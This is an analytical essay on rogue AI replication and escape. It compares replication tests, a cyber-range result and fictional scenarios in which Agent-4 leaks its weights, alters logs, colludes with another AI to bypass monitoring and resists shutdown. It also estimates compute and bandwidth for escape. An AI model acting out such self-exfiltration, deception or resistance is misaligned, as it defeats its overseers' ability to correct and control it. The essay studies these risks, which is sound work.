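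When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it still used rogue replication as one of its threat models, alongside the automation of AI research. It judged that further incremental development was unlikely to pose either risk. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text, and the judgment applied only if existing trends held. Models improved at hacking very quickly over the following year.

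### Hammond's weak AIs

Samuel Hammond's essay series *AI and Leviathan* (2023) gives escaped AIs a much smaller part. It begins with imaginary glasses that let anyone see through walls and clothing. They would help people notice tumours early but would also be a disaster for privacy and security. The glasses have no goals, and they cause trouble because everybody gets them at once.

Hammond thinks AI will be disruptive in a similar way. In the second part of *AI and Leviathan*, he argues that people who worry about AI safety focus on AI's direct effects, and that its indirect effects on society and institutions are "an enormous blind spot". In his story, weak AIs leak out and people have to deal with them, but institutions have more trouble with the AIs that everyone uses on purpose.

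Hammond and METR put events in the same order but disagree about how much the escaped AIs matter. A few thousand rogue AIs would be a serious force if capable AIs were scarce, but in Hammond's scenario they would be outnumbered by AIs working for companies, governments and ordinary criminals. This somewhat supports METR's decision about priorities, assuming the other AIs are loyal to the people running them.

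### Replication tests in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a set of tests called RepliBench. It covers four abilities: getting money and computers, copying weights out, installing them elsewhere and staying in place afterwards. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest versions.

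In RepliBench's 2025 tests, models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. METR had expected identity checks to be a fairly small obstacle, and these results suggest that view was slightly premature. RepliBench also scored each ability separately, so a model that did well might still have failed to combine them.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that success on the institute's simplified replication tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. AISI had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

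Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade combined these steps in one test in May 2026. An agent had to break into a second computer, copy a model's weights to it and get the new copy to answer questions. The open models, all from the Qwen family, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT agents couldn't reach their own weights, so they copied Qwen's weights instead.

| Model | Working copy, leaving out refusals | Working copy, all runs |
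|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

The two columns differ because some models often refused to attack the computer. Leaving out refusals makes sense for a test of ability, and the results without them are the better guide to what a rogue AI that wants to replicate could do. Refusals still matter for estimating how often a released model would comply with a request to attack.

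The older models in these tests could already break in easily. Claude Opus 4 got full control of the target every time but usually failed to move the weights or start them up. Over nine months, the Claude models therefore improved mostly at installing a large model on an unfamiliar machine.

The copies could also make more copies. Qwen3.6-27B, given a single instruction, spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. If every copy could make another each hour without failing, one AI would become about a thousand in ten hours. Air and colleagues cite ten days as the time a typical company takes to detect an intruder.

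In practice, an AI would run out of suitable machines long before that. Each target in the tests had one easy flaw, no defences, and login details that a real website would rarely expose. The agents had the target's address, and every target had the expensive chips that the copy needed. Air and colleagues didn't test how hard it is to find such machines on the internet, reachable and badly secured, but they think this is probably the main obstacle for today's open models.

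The tests also left out earning money and hiding, which METR's population needs to do. The researchers supplied the computers that the copies ran on and stopped the experiment after the third copy. The results show that a small model can spread across machines like these, but not that it could last a month on machines whose owners want them back.

Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using such agents than about AIs acting outside human control. That seems right for the near future, because a criminal can supply the money, the first computers and the motive, which leaves the AI much less to do by itself. The criminal might still lose control of the copies, and some of them would then become rogue AIs without having aimed to.

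### The December 2026 cyber range

Evidence that AI models can break into better-defended computers became much stronger on December 1, 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took control of the network without human help in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the totals as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

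Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A rogue population with the income METR imagined could easily afford that.

AISI attached a number of conditions to the result:

- It had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.
- The network had automatic protection but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an attack.
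- Some of Windows's security features were off, and the software lacked the latest updates.
- A mistake in the setup let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without any passwords.
- The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services.

The missing safeguards matter less for a rogue AI than for the public version of these models. Many safeguards run on the developer's servers and wouldn't be copied with the weights, and an AI that wanted to break into a computer would have no reason to refuse. The missing security staff matter much more, because an AI running on other people's machines has to avoid notice for as long as it stays there.

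The models also had the narrow goal of obtaining one administrator's password data. They had no internet connection, and the test didn't require them to install copies of themselves or keep control of the network afterwards. Frontier models may also need much more hardware than the small Qwen models, so a hacked office network often couldn't run them. Zero Energy is good evidence that an escaped frontier model could get into systems it wasn't supposed to access, but it provides very little evidence about how long the model could remain there.

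An accident at the same institute gives a rough idea of what happens when agents are monitored. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a security challenge that the institute ran 122 times in July 2026 with agents that had access to the open internet. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. But AISI controlled the experiment, and a copy on a hidden server would be harder to stop.

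Hacking ability like this may soon be available without any escape. In tests up to February 2026, AISI found that open models trailed the best models at hacking by less than in 2025, when the gap was 6 to 10 months. Peter Haigh, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, expects open models to match the Zero Energy result during 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Anyone could then download a model with these skills, remove its safeguards and set it loose, while the developers went on to build something more capable.

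## The same world with an escape added

Two later scenarios take the world of *AI 2027* and have Agent-4 escape. Alvin Ånestrand's *Rogue Replication Timeline* appeared at the end of May 2025, about eight weeks after the original. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Steven Veld wrote it as a scholar on MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and Kokotajlo and Lifland helped to choose its main events. Both scenarios keep most of the original's models and dates, so it is easier to trace a change in the order of events to a particular assumption than it would be with unrelated stories.

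Both also revise the same weak point. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and it doesn't resist. Kokotajlo, in remarks published with Veld's scenario, called this a flaw and said that Agent-4 would realistically find a way to fight. Readers had already asked why it didn't plant a back door in the company's network, or let a competitor steal its weights in a way it could deny. One *AI 2027* author replied that Agent-4 might be superb at research but poor at corporate politics, and that breaking out while people were still collecting evidence would be very risky. Nobody had tried these strategies in the team's wargames.

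### A million weak AIs

In Ånestrand's timeline, the first rogue AIs come from a model that anyone can download, not from an escape. A company develops the first AI able to replicate by itself in early 2026, but nothing happens for about six months, until somebody publicly releases a sufficiently capable model. Some people run it carelessly, and others deliberately send out copies with a mission, instructions to replicate and some starting cryptocurrency.

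By November 2026 there are about 100,000 of them. Ånestrand divides them by what they are trying to do:

- 70 percent earn money, legally or not, and spend most of it on more computers;
- 20 percent carry out cyberwarfare, usually with a government's money behind them;
- 7 percent have other goals, such as helping people or spreading a message;
- 3 percent want to cause destruction, and governments hunt these first.

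Many of the money-making AIs still send part of their income to whoever launched them. Ånestrand counts them as rogue because nobody controls them anymore, which is a fairly broad definition. An AI that commits fraud on its owner's instructions is dangerous, but it isn't obviously misaligned.

These AIs can improve themselves only by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further, or by improving their scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. Some join online communities of humans and AIs that work on self-improvement. Even so, the rogue AIs remain far less capable than the models inside the big companies. When the public briefly panics about self-improving rogues, experts point out that even the companies' internal models speed up research only slightly, and that the rogues lack the computing power to do much.

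The rogue population becomes much more capable in early 2027, but through OpenBrain's training rather than its own. After China steals Agent-2, the US government sends copies of it on autonomous cyber operations, and some of the copies rent cloud computers. One provider notices large cryptocurrency payments and workloads that need an unusual amount of memory, and works out what it is hosting. If it told the authorities, they would probably confiscate the machines without compensation, so the provider, or one of its employees, copies the weights and sells access on the dark web. Other people persuade copies of Agent-2 to hand over their weights.

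Within a month anyone with enough computers can run Agent-2, and it displaces most of the older rogue AIs. By April there are about a million. The rogue population therefore keeps up with the frontier because newer AIs replace older ones.

Agent-2 escapes because the US government lets copies of it operate autonomously and some of them rent cloud computers. OpenBrain's own security has no bearing on this route, so the escape is also a useful correction to stories about a single guarded datacenter.

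By this point in Ånestrand's timeline, rogue AIs attack power plants and ports, some protests against AI draw more than 50,000 people, and a fifth of the public thinks AIs should have legal rights. Yet OpenBrain's net approval rating is −32, compared with −28 in *AI 2027*, and 8 percent of Americans name AI as the country's biggest problem, compared with 5 percent. These differences are surprisingly small for a world with a million rogue AIs. Ånestrand considered the early rogues too weak to disturb the main plot, so he kept most of the original's events until Agent-4 breaks out, which probably explains why so little differs. Because he assumed that weak rogue AIs would leave the frontier companies undisturbed, the timeline isn't evidence that they would.

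### The forecasts behind the count

Ånestrand made separate forecasts of when AIs will be able to replicate, what might set off the first wave, and how many rogue AIs there could be. Growth in the story is exponential at first and then slows. The rogue population rises tenfold between November 2026 and April 2027, doubling roughly every six weeks. By mid-2027 it has reached 1.7 million, less than double the April figure.

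Hardware limits how many copies of an escaped AI can run. When a reader suggested that rogue AIs would build up power bases of human followers, Ånestrand replied that he too had at first expected larger effects. But Agent-2 is such a large model that he thought there could be at most a few million rogue copies. A bigger model needs more hardware for every copy, so an escaping AI faces a trade-off between its size and the number of copies it can run.

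Ånestrand also expected rogue AIs to lag the frontier. In a discussion of bioweapons, he noted that openly released models trail the best closed ones by a few months, and hoped that even the most reckless companies would hesitate to release anything like Agent-3. Rogue AIs would then trail by a few months too. Agent-2's leak is an exception, because it puts a frontier model in criminals' hands within weeks.

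The timeline's first dates have passed, and by early December 2026 no population of 100,000 self-funding AIs had come to light. One like Ånestrand's would be hard to miss, since in that scenario governments set up teams to hunt the AIs and newspapers cover them. The closest real events were smaller and began differently. Philip Torr, an engineering professor at Oxford, told Scientific American that the OpenAI model behind July's attack on Hugging Face "wasn't malicious" and was doing what its training had optimised it to do. In September, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described stray AI agent activity that researchers had found online, most of it minor. OpenAI had acknowledged only one case, on a German wiki.

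None of this involved AIs earning money to pay for more copies of themselves. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote both *AI 2027* and the research that Axios covered, said his team had "undersold" how misaligned AIs would be so early. So misbehaviour seems to be ahead of schedule and replication behind it.

It is too soon to call the replication forecast wrong, though. The AI Futures Project has estimated that AI is progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. At that rate, events the scenario dates to mid-2026 would happen between about August and December 2026, and those it dates to November 2026 would happen between January and July 2027. The forecast also depends on AIs being able to fund themselves and stay hidden, two abilities that the replication tests on open models didn't cover.

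### Four earlier escapes compared

Adding a million copies of Agent-2 to *AI 2027* would leave most of its plot intact, but adding an escaped Agent-4 would mean rewriting most of it. Before writing the part about Agent-4, Ånestrand compared four scenarios in which AIs escape: Clymer's, Mukobi's, Branwen's and Hammond's. He looked at what each assumed to decide what his own Agent-4 should do, not to judge which was most plausible.

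Two of the four escapes, U3's and Clippy's, go unnoticed. People know about ALICE's escape in Mukobi's story and about the weak AIs in Hammond's.

Ånestrand also compared where the AIs improve afterwards. U3 improves mainly at OpenEye, while Clippy does so on hijacked devices. Mukobi's story ends before the question arises. Hammond assumes that advanced AI needs enormous computing power and takes many years to arrive, so Ånestrand inferred that the rogue AIs in that world couldn't improve very fast.

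In these four stories, the AIs that clearly keep growing are the ones that escaped unnoticed. That makes sense, because a developer that knew U3 had escaped would stop improving it, and the owners of hacked devices would try to disconnect Clippy. But four stories are far too few to establish a pattern, and they don't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of strength. Hammond's AIs are both weak and visible, so either trait could explain why they matter so little.

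In Ånestrand's version, people notice Agent-4's escape at once, but its capabilities keep growing. None of the four scenarios has this combination, and he called the result "a confusing mix of all scenarios".

### Agent-4 breaks out

In the timeline, an engineered pandemic begins in August 2027, and nobody knows whether terrorists using Agent-2 or careless researchers caused it. By October, OpenBrain plans to replace Agent-4 with a safer AI, as in the slowdown ending. Agent-4 realises this, carries out a carefully prepared escape and copies itself across many computer systems. It then starts to develop Agent-5.

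In his preparatory comparison, Ånestrand expected to have Agent-4 do this work outside OpenBrain's datacenters rather than inside them, as in *AI 2027*. He thought it would keep a low profile, since a visible threat might lead governments to shut down AI chips around the world. OpenBrain would probably send modified copies of Agent-4 to hunt the escaped ones. He also assumed Agent-4 had made some progress before leaving, so Agent-5 would arrive only slightly late.

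The assumption of a short delay matters a lot. If Agent-4 has nearly finished designing its successor at OpenBrain, it mainly needs to take the design with it and find somewhere to run it. If it has barely started, it has to repeat a large research programme while people are looking for it. The first case is much closer to Clymer's order, in which the growth happens at the developer, and the second is closer to Branwen's.

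Agent-5 appears but doesn't win. The break-out frightens the United States and China into working together, and they build an aligned superintelligence called Consensus-1. (In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI of that name secretly serves the misaligned AIs.) The two countries also introduce secure hardware that rogue AIs can't use. Agent-5 then faces an opponent with far more resources, and each side could catastrophically damage the other. Agent-5 accepts territory in space in return for peace, and the world settles into two political halves of roughly equal power.

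An AI that escapes and then builds a more capable successor has done what Clippy did. But Clippy needed less than a week, while Agent-5's opponents have months and the computers of two superpowers.

### Three American companies and a deliberate theft

Veld changed two main assumptions of *AI 2027*. First, OpenBrain has two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each a month behind at the start of 2027. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's competitors were three to nine months behind. Second, Agent-4 escapes. Veld kept the dates the same to avoid changing too much at once.

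The rivalry pushes all three companies to sell their best models early. A hospital network asks NeuroMorph's Neuro-2 to update the software that dispenses medicine, and the AI removes a safety check to make the software faster. Four patients die of overdoses. NeuroMorph's logs show that the AI knew about the danger and didn't mention it. Congress responds by requiring companies to give the Department of Energy their model weights for testing, and NeuroMorph more than doubles the share of its computing power that goes to safety. Elaris uses NeuroMorph's research to build Elara-3, which is mostly aligned.

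In September OpenBrain's Agent-4 becomes hostile to its developer's aims, as in the original. This version is also very good at prediction, and it sees a substantial chance that OpenBrain will catch it, so it plans ahead. Evidence against it builds up during the month, and a group of researchers circulates a memo about their concerns.

Agent-4 then decides to leave, but it treats copying out its own weights as a last resort. If it escaped alone, it would have few computers, no excuse if caught and no powerful allies. Chinese hackers often try to steal OpenBrain's models, so Agent-4 uses its role in the company's security to let the next attempt succeed. Even the hackers don't know they had help. As with U3, this is both theft and self-exfiltration.

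The weights arrive at DeepCent, where a misaligned AI called Deep-1 already handles security, writes training code and picks the experiments. The staff ask Deep-1 to study the stolen model. Deep-1 starts a few copies of it, bypasses the company's monitoring and talks to them. The two AIs agree to cooperate. Because neither trusts the other, they combine hundreds of thousands of copies into one group in which each AI depends on the other.

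Veld's Agent-4 avoids a problem in Clymer's story, where U3 has to fool researchers in three countries. Agent-4 only has to win over an AI that has already fooled its own developer. The solution is neat, but it requires a misaligned AI to be running the rival company when the weights arrive, and to prefer a partnership to taking what it can from Agent-4.

### Growth for the ally, copies for Agent-4

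Capabilities continue to grow after this escape, but mostly in Deep-1. Agent-4 supplies improvements to Deep-1's algorithms, and within weeks Deep-1 is nearly as capable as Agent-4, so DeepCent renames it Deep-2. The growth therefore happens outside OpenBrain but inside another developer, DeepCent, which willingly provides its own computers.

In the United States, someone leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. The president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to examine each other, and they run hundreds of tests in a week. Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has altered its own logs and draws attention to everything suspicious about Elara-3, so human experts can't be certain. The White House decides that "more likely than not" is enough and has OpenBrain shut Agent-4 down.

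DeepCent freezes its copies of Agent-4 too, partly because it now has Deep-2 and no longer needs them. So the theft gives Agent-4 only a few weeks of safety. Before the last copies stop, Agent-4 sends its weights to cryptocurrency-mining sites and small cloud providers around the world as a last resort.

In early November, Agent-4 goes much further and publishes its weights everywhere it can. It protects its goals from retraining so well that it can let anyone run it. It also writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, claiming that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. The US offers other countries a share of its computing power if they allow inspections, but more than a dozen, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and start using Agent-4. Agent-4 also quietly helps criminals so that governments will need its help against crime.

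Agent-4 can now use national datacenters and influence military systems, and it has copies all over the world, but it doesn't build Agent-5. The United States has moved most of OpenBrain's computers to Elaris, where over 300,000 automated researchers are improving Elara-3. Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate their chance of a successful takeover at only 10 percent and know that they will soon fall behind.

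Agent-4 and Deep-2 try to provoke a war, and in December Iran attacks an Elaris datacenter in the United Arab Emirates with drones. When the US responds with restraint, the two AIs offer Elara-3 a deal in which Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. A public treaty shuts down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power for several months, until Consensus-1, which the AIs design together, can enforce the agreement.

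### The change that produces the escape

| | *AI 2027*, race ending | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | *Rogue Replication Timeline* | Veld's scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of replacement | Low, since Agent-4 designs its successor | High | High, from a planned safer AI | High, from September |
| OpenBrain's lead | Two months over DeepCent | Two months over DeepCent | About two months after Agent-2 leaks | One month over two US rivals in January, then growing |
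| Detection | Signs of sabotage, but no escape | Proof of sabotage, but no escape | People notice the escape | The theft goes unnoticed, then Agent-4 publishes its weights |
| Order | Growth inside | Growth inside, then shutdown | Growth inside, escape, more growth outside | Growth inside, escape, growth of an ally, then more copies |
| Ending | AIs kill almost everyone | Aligned US superintelligence, deal with China's AI | Aligned Consensus-1, deal with Agent-5 | Treaty, with three-quarters of space going to misaligned AIs |

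Agent-4 faces replacement in only one of the two endings of *AI 2027* but stays in both, so in that world the threat of replacement isn't enough to make it leave. Both rewrites keep the threat and add an AI that is willing and ready to resist, and because of this change the AI escapes in both. A narrow lead isn't necessary, because the slowdown ending produces the same threat without any close American rival.

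Rivals do make the threat more serious in Veld's version. Elara-3 gives the government a second opinion on Agent-4 and a replacement for it, so the government would lose less by shutting Agent-4 down. Lifland had suggested that an AI might have to escape if another company's aligned AI could prove it was misaligned. Veld's version comes close to that case. Elara-3 can't prove that Agent-4 is misaligned, but its doubts are enough to make the threat serious. Having a usable alternative seems to matter more here than the one-month gap, since OpenBrain has pulled further ahead by the summer.

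None of this is evidence about what a real AI would do, because Veld and Ånestrand both decided that Agent-4 would resist before working out what followed. The comparison is more informative about the time after the escape, where the rewrites disagree. The same AI escapes in the same month in both, yet Ånestrand's Agent-4 builds a successor and Veld's doesn't, although Veld's has whole governments as hosts. In Ånestrand's version, Agent-4 starts work on Agent-5 before it escapes, and Ånestrand assumes it can finish outside. Veld assumes that the American advantage in computing power will decide any race to improve.

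The cause of the different endings is harder to identify, because Ånestrand changed both the early wave of rogue AIs and Agent-4's behaviour. In his timeline, more than a year of rogue AIs has given governments monitoring systems and a reason to cooperate, and he credits the constant crises with making the later treaty possible. But the same period has also created black markets, cloud providers that profit from rogue customers, and a few million human sympathisers, all of which could help Agent-4. Readers therefore can't tell how the October escape would have gone in a world that hadn't seen a rogue AI before.

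Veld's ending has even more possible causes, because he also made alignment slightly easier, the US government more competent and the AIs more persuasive. He says Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, and without Elara-3 the US would have had no trustworthy AI to back with its computers. One reader doubted that four hospital deaths would change anything, and guessed it would take about 10,000. Kokotajlo found the sequence of upheaval and treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he said similar things often happen in the team's exercises. Veld thought the deal could equally well collapse into a world war, and chose the version where it holds largely because it was easier to model.

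## Where the computing power for growth is

In these scenarios, an AI needs computers for experiments and training, but the scenarios differ on whether an escaped AI could get enough of them. Veld assumes that Agent-4 couldn't, while Ånestrand's Agent-4 and Branwen's Clippy both build successors after escaping.

### Running copies, fine-tuning and training

An escaped AI could use its computers to run copies of itself, fine-tune itself or train a stronger model from scratch. These need very different amounts of computing power. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, uses it to convert all kinds of AI chip into numbers of Nvidia H100s. Dean bases the conversion on processing speed, which matters most for training but is also a good guide to how many copies a cluster can run.

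Running copies is relatively cheap. In *AI 2027*, all 200,000 copies of Agent-3 take up only 6 percent of OpenBrain's computing power.

The cost of fine-tuning varies widely. In Clymer's story, OpenEye improves existing models by rewarding correct answers, and one such training run costs about $1 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2025. U3's escaped copies have 10,000 H100s. Renting that many chips would cost between $600,000 and $960,000 a day at the prices Air and colleagues gave. An escaped AI with those chips could do some fine-tuning, but it would have to stop nearly everything else, because a $10 million run would occupy all of them for 10 to 17 days and a $100 million run for roughly three and a half to five and a half months.

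Training a stronger model from scratch is much harder. *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain the equivalent of 2.5 million H100 chips in late 2025 and says that its new datacenters could complete a training run of 10²⁸ operations (individual additions and multiplications) in 150 days. If 2.5 million chips can do that, the time for other runs can be calculated from the number of operations and chips.

| Training run | Operations | On 2.5 million H100s | On 10,000 H100s |
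|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 7 hours | 75 days |
| OpenBrain's Agent-0 | 10²⁷ | 15 days | 10 years |
| OpenBrain's next big run | 10²⁸ | 150 days | 103 years |

So U3's escaped copies could repeat the training of GPT-4, a model from 2023, in a couple of months, but they couldn't train anything like OpenBrain's next model in a useful time with the same methods. The table also leaves out the experiments researchers run beforehand to decide what to train.

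### A gap of 250 to 1

The last two columns mix two stories, so they illustrate the size of the problem and are not a forecast. Clymer's 10,000 chips are also only what U3 has collected after spending all its outside income on chips for a few months. Still, the comparison shows how much depends on one assumption about how strongly computing power affects research speed.

If research speed is proportional to computing power raised to the exponent *a*, an outside effort with 1/250 of the chips runs at (1/250)ᵃ of the inside speed.

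| Value of *a* | Outside speed compared with inside | Time outside to match one month inside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/250 | 21 years |
| 0.5 | about 1/16 | 16 months |
| 0.25 | about 1/4 | 4 months |

*AI 2027* seems to assume a value near 1 for at least one case. DeepCent has about half of OpenBrain's computing power and, even with the stolen Agent-2, progresses about half as fast, mainly because it is short of chips. Kokotajlo told a reader on the AI Futures Project blog that he expects strong returns to scale and that small outfits will find it very hard to compete with giant datacenters.

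Another reason to expect *a* to be fairly high is that, in a company where AIs do the research, the researchers run on the same kind of chips as the experiments, so an effort with fewer chips has fewer of both. But 300,000 copies of Agent-4 must often duplicate one another's work, and researchers can sometimes learn as much from small experiments as from large ones, both of which would lower *a*. Nobody has measured *a* for research that AIs do by themselves. An effort with fewer chips would be in a hopeless position if *a* were 1, and in a bad but not hopeless one if it were 0.5.

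Better algorithms could close the gap. If they let each outside chip do the work of several inside chips, the escaped AI needs a 250-fold advantage whatever the value of *a*. If they speed up research directly, for instance by helping the AI choose better experiments, it needs a 250-fold advantage when *a* is 1 but only a 16-fold advantage when *a* is 0.5. RAND, an American research organisation, estimates that better algorithms increase effective computing power roughly threefold each year. At that rate, a 250-fold advantage is about five years of progress.

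The developer must also lack the same advantage. When an AI copies itself out, the developer still has the original, which has the same knowledge as the copy and 250 times as many chips. The copy would do better if the AI had withheld some discoveries from the developer before the escape, as Agent-4 does with its work on reading an AI's thoughts.

### How many chips are really outside

OpenBrain's 2.5 million chips turned out to be a little more than a real company had. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI used only about half of its computing power for research and training that year, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, and used the rest to serve customers. By these estimates, OpenAI had about 170 times as much computing power as U3's escaped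 copies, or 85 times as much for research and training if the copies used all of theirs for research.

OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and another year like that would widen the gap to 680 to 1 against an AI that stayed at 10,000 chips. Google's supply has also grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips it makes for Google, in the third quarter of 2026.

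But Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. The other chips were used to recommend videos, run smaller companies' models or do work for cloud customers. An AI that got hold of 1 percent of those other chips would have at least 80,000 H100-equivalents, and the gap with OpenAI would shrink to about 20 to 1.

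Lifland's argument that an escaped AI would find few chips to seize therefore depends mainly on the AI's need to go unnoticed. The chips exist, but somebody is paying for them and wants to use them. Rental prices had risen by about 30 percent by May 2026. That January, Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, said that shortages of parts such as memory chips were limiting how fast AI could grow (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent a datacenter of about 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of another, a contract that a rogue AI could hardly sign in secret.

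Epoch AI also expects the leading developers' share to grow. In its simplest illustration, the top two go from 20 percent of the world's computing power to about 80 percent within five years. The remaining chips would still outnumber today's, but an AI using them would be further behind the leading developers.

### Clippy's billion devices

Branwen's Clippy has plenty of computing power, but it is scattered across a billion devices. In ordinary training, chips have to share their results after every small step, so developers put them close together. OpenBrain's datacenters are spread across the United States, but it spends billions on fibre cables to connect them. In 2022 it was reasonable to think that this problem alone made Clippy's training run impossible.

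Researchers have since made scattered training much more practical. In the DiLoCo method, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging updates with the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presented a newer version from Google. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this version trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. It used 236 times less bandwidth than the ordinary method, and the model did as well on standard tests as one trained in a single datacenter. Sites can use different generations of chips, and if one site fails, the others can keep training.

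Home connections are slower. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested training over the public internet at 100 and 200 megabits per second. With eight machines exchanging updates every 100 steps, the hardware was busy only 36 percent of the time on the slower connection. Exchanging every 1,000 steps raised that to 85 percent but made the model much worse at predicting text, increasing its perplexity (lower is better) from 18.7 to 28.2. With sixteen machines exchanging every 100 steps, the hardware was busy only 21 percent of the time.

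Clippy's model is also too large for any ordinary device. Its weights take up 50 terabytes, so if each device could spare 16 gigabytes of memory, about 3,000 devices would have to share one copy. At 100 megabits per second, each device could send its share of an update in about 20 minutes, and Branwen allows several hours for this. The main difficulty would be passing intermediate results between devices at every step, over home connections, while their owners switched them off and on. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* suggests that splitting a model into consecutive stages suits slow connections fairly well, but its experiments didn't test this.

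The recent results therefore make Clippy's plan less absurd, but they are far from showing that it would work. The plan involves a billion machines rather than sixteen, and Clippy2 is far larger than any model in these tests.

They matter more for an AI like U3. Its 10,000 H100s are in hidden clusters around the world, and a few clusters of good chips with fast connections resemble the Google experiment much more than a billion phones and laptops do. U3 could probably train one model across several clusters, so it wouldn't need one large, conspicuous datacenter, but it would still have only 10,000 chips.

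### Getting the weights out

The size of the weights affects when an AI can leave, because a large file takes time to send. A 10-terabyte file takes about 22 hours to copy at 1 gigabit per second and about three months at 10 megabits per second.

| Model | File size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 | 3 terabytes | 7 hours | 4 weeks |
| Sable | 8 terabytes | 18 hours | 2½ months |
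| Agent-3 | 10 terabytes | 22 hours | 3 months |
| Clippy, at its escape | 50 terabytes | 4½ days | 15 months |

The thieves who copy Agent-2 in under two hours must be downloading it from OpenBrain's servers at more than 3 gigabits per second. Clippy appears to copy its 50 terabytes in a night, which would take about 14 gigabits per second for eight hours. A server that hosts a badly written website probably doesn't have that fast a connection or that much free storage.

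After Agent-2 is stolen, OpenBrain closes many of the fast connections out of its datacenters. *AI 2027* says that a similar attempt to steal Agent-3 would then take more than three months. That delay is a strong defence because AI improves so quickly in the story. A three-month copy of Agent-4 begun in September 2027 would finish in December, when Agent-5 is already advising the cabinet. OpenBrain has also updated its models' weights every day since Agent-2, so the AI would need to find or keep an old version that stayed the same during the copying.

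The defence has gaps. OpenBrain keeps fast links between its training datacenters because they have to exchange weights. A person can also carry a drive out of a building, and an informant takes a compressed version of U3 out of OpenEye. In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) expects frontier models to grow until early 2027 and then shrink as AIs find more efficient designs, so an AI that waited might find it easier to escape.

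Dean grades developers on RAND's five-level scale. Level 3 means protection against major criminal groups and insiders with budgets of up to $1 million, and level 5 means protection against the most capable governments with budgets of up to $1 billion. A developer reaches a level if it has a 95 percent chance of preventing such attackers from stealing its best weights within two months, though the scenario describes OpenBrain's later protection as lasting three months. To protect a 10-terabyte file for two to three months, OpenBrain would have to keep leaks below about 10 to 15 megabits per second, which is slower than many home internet connections.

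In Dean's forecast, most leading American companies stay at level 2 until 2026, and OpenBrain reaches level 4 only after the theft. An expert speaking in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gave a similar estimate for real companies. The expert thought most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, while a few were starting on parts of level 4 and some were well behind. The expert stressed that this was an informed guess because companies don't publish their levels.

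These levels describe attacks by people, but a model that writes the company's code and watches its network is better placed than most spies. Dean treats that danger separately, and says an AI has fully subverted a cluster when people can't switch it off without physically altering something. Slow connections don't prevent this.

They do little to protect research secrets either. Dean counts a leak of 1 kilobyte of the month's most important ideas as serious, compared with 2 terabytes for a model's weights. He calls this a millionfold difference, but his figures give a factor of two billion. An AI could send someone the recipe for a better model long before it could send the model itself, but they would still need enough chips to use it.

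### Growth inside developers so far

If AIs are already speeding up research at the companies that made them, an AI has more to gain by staying. The evidence from Google in late 2026 is mixed.

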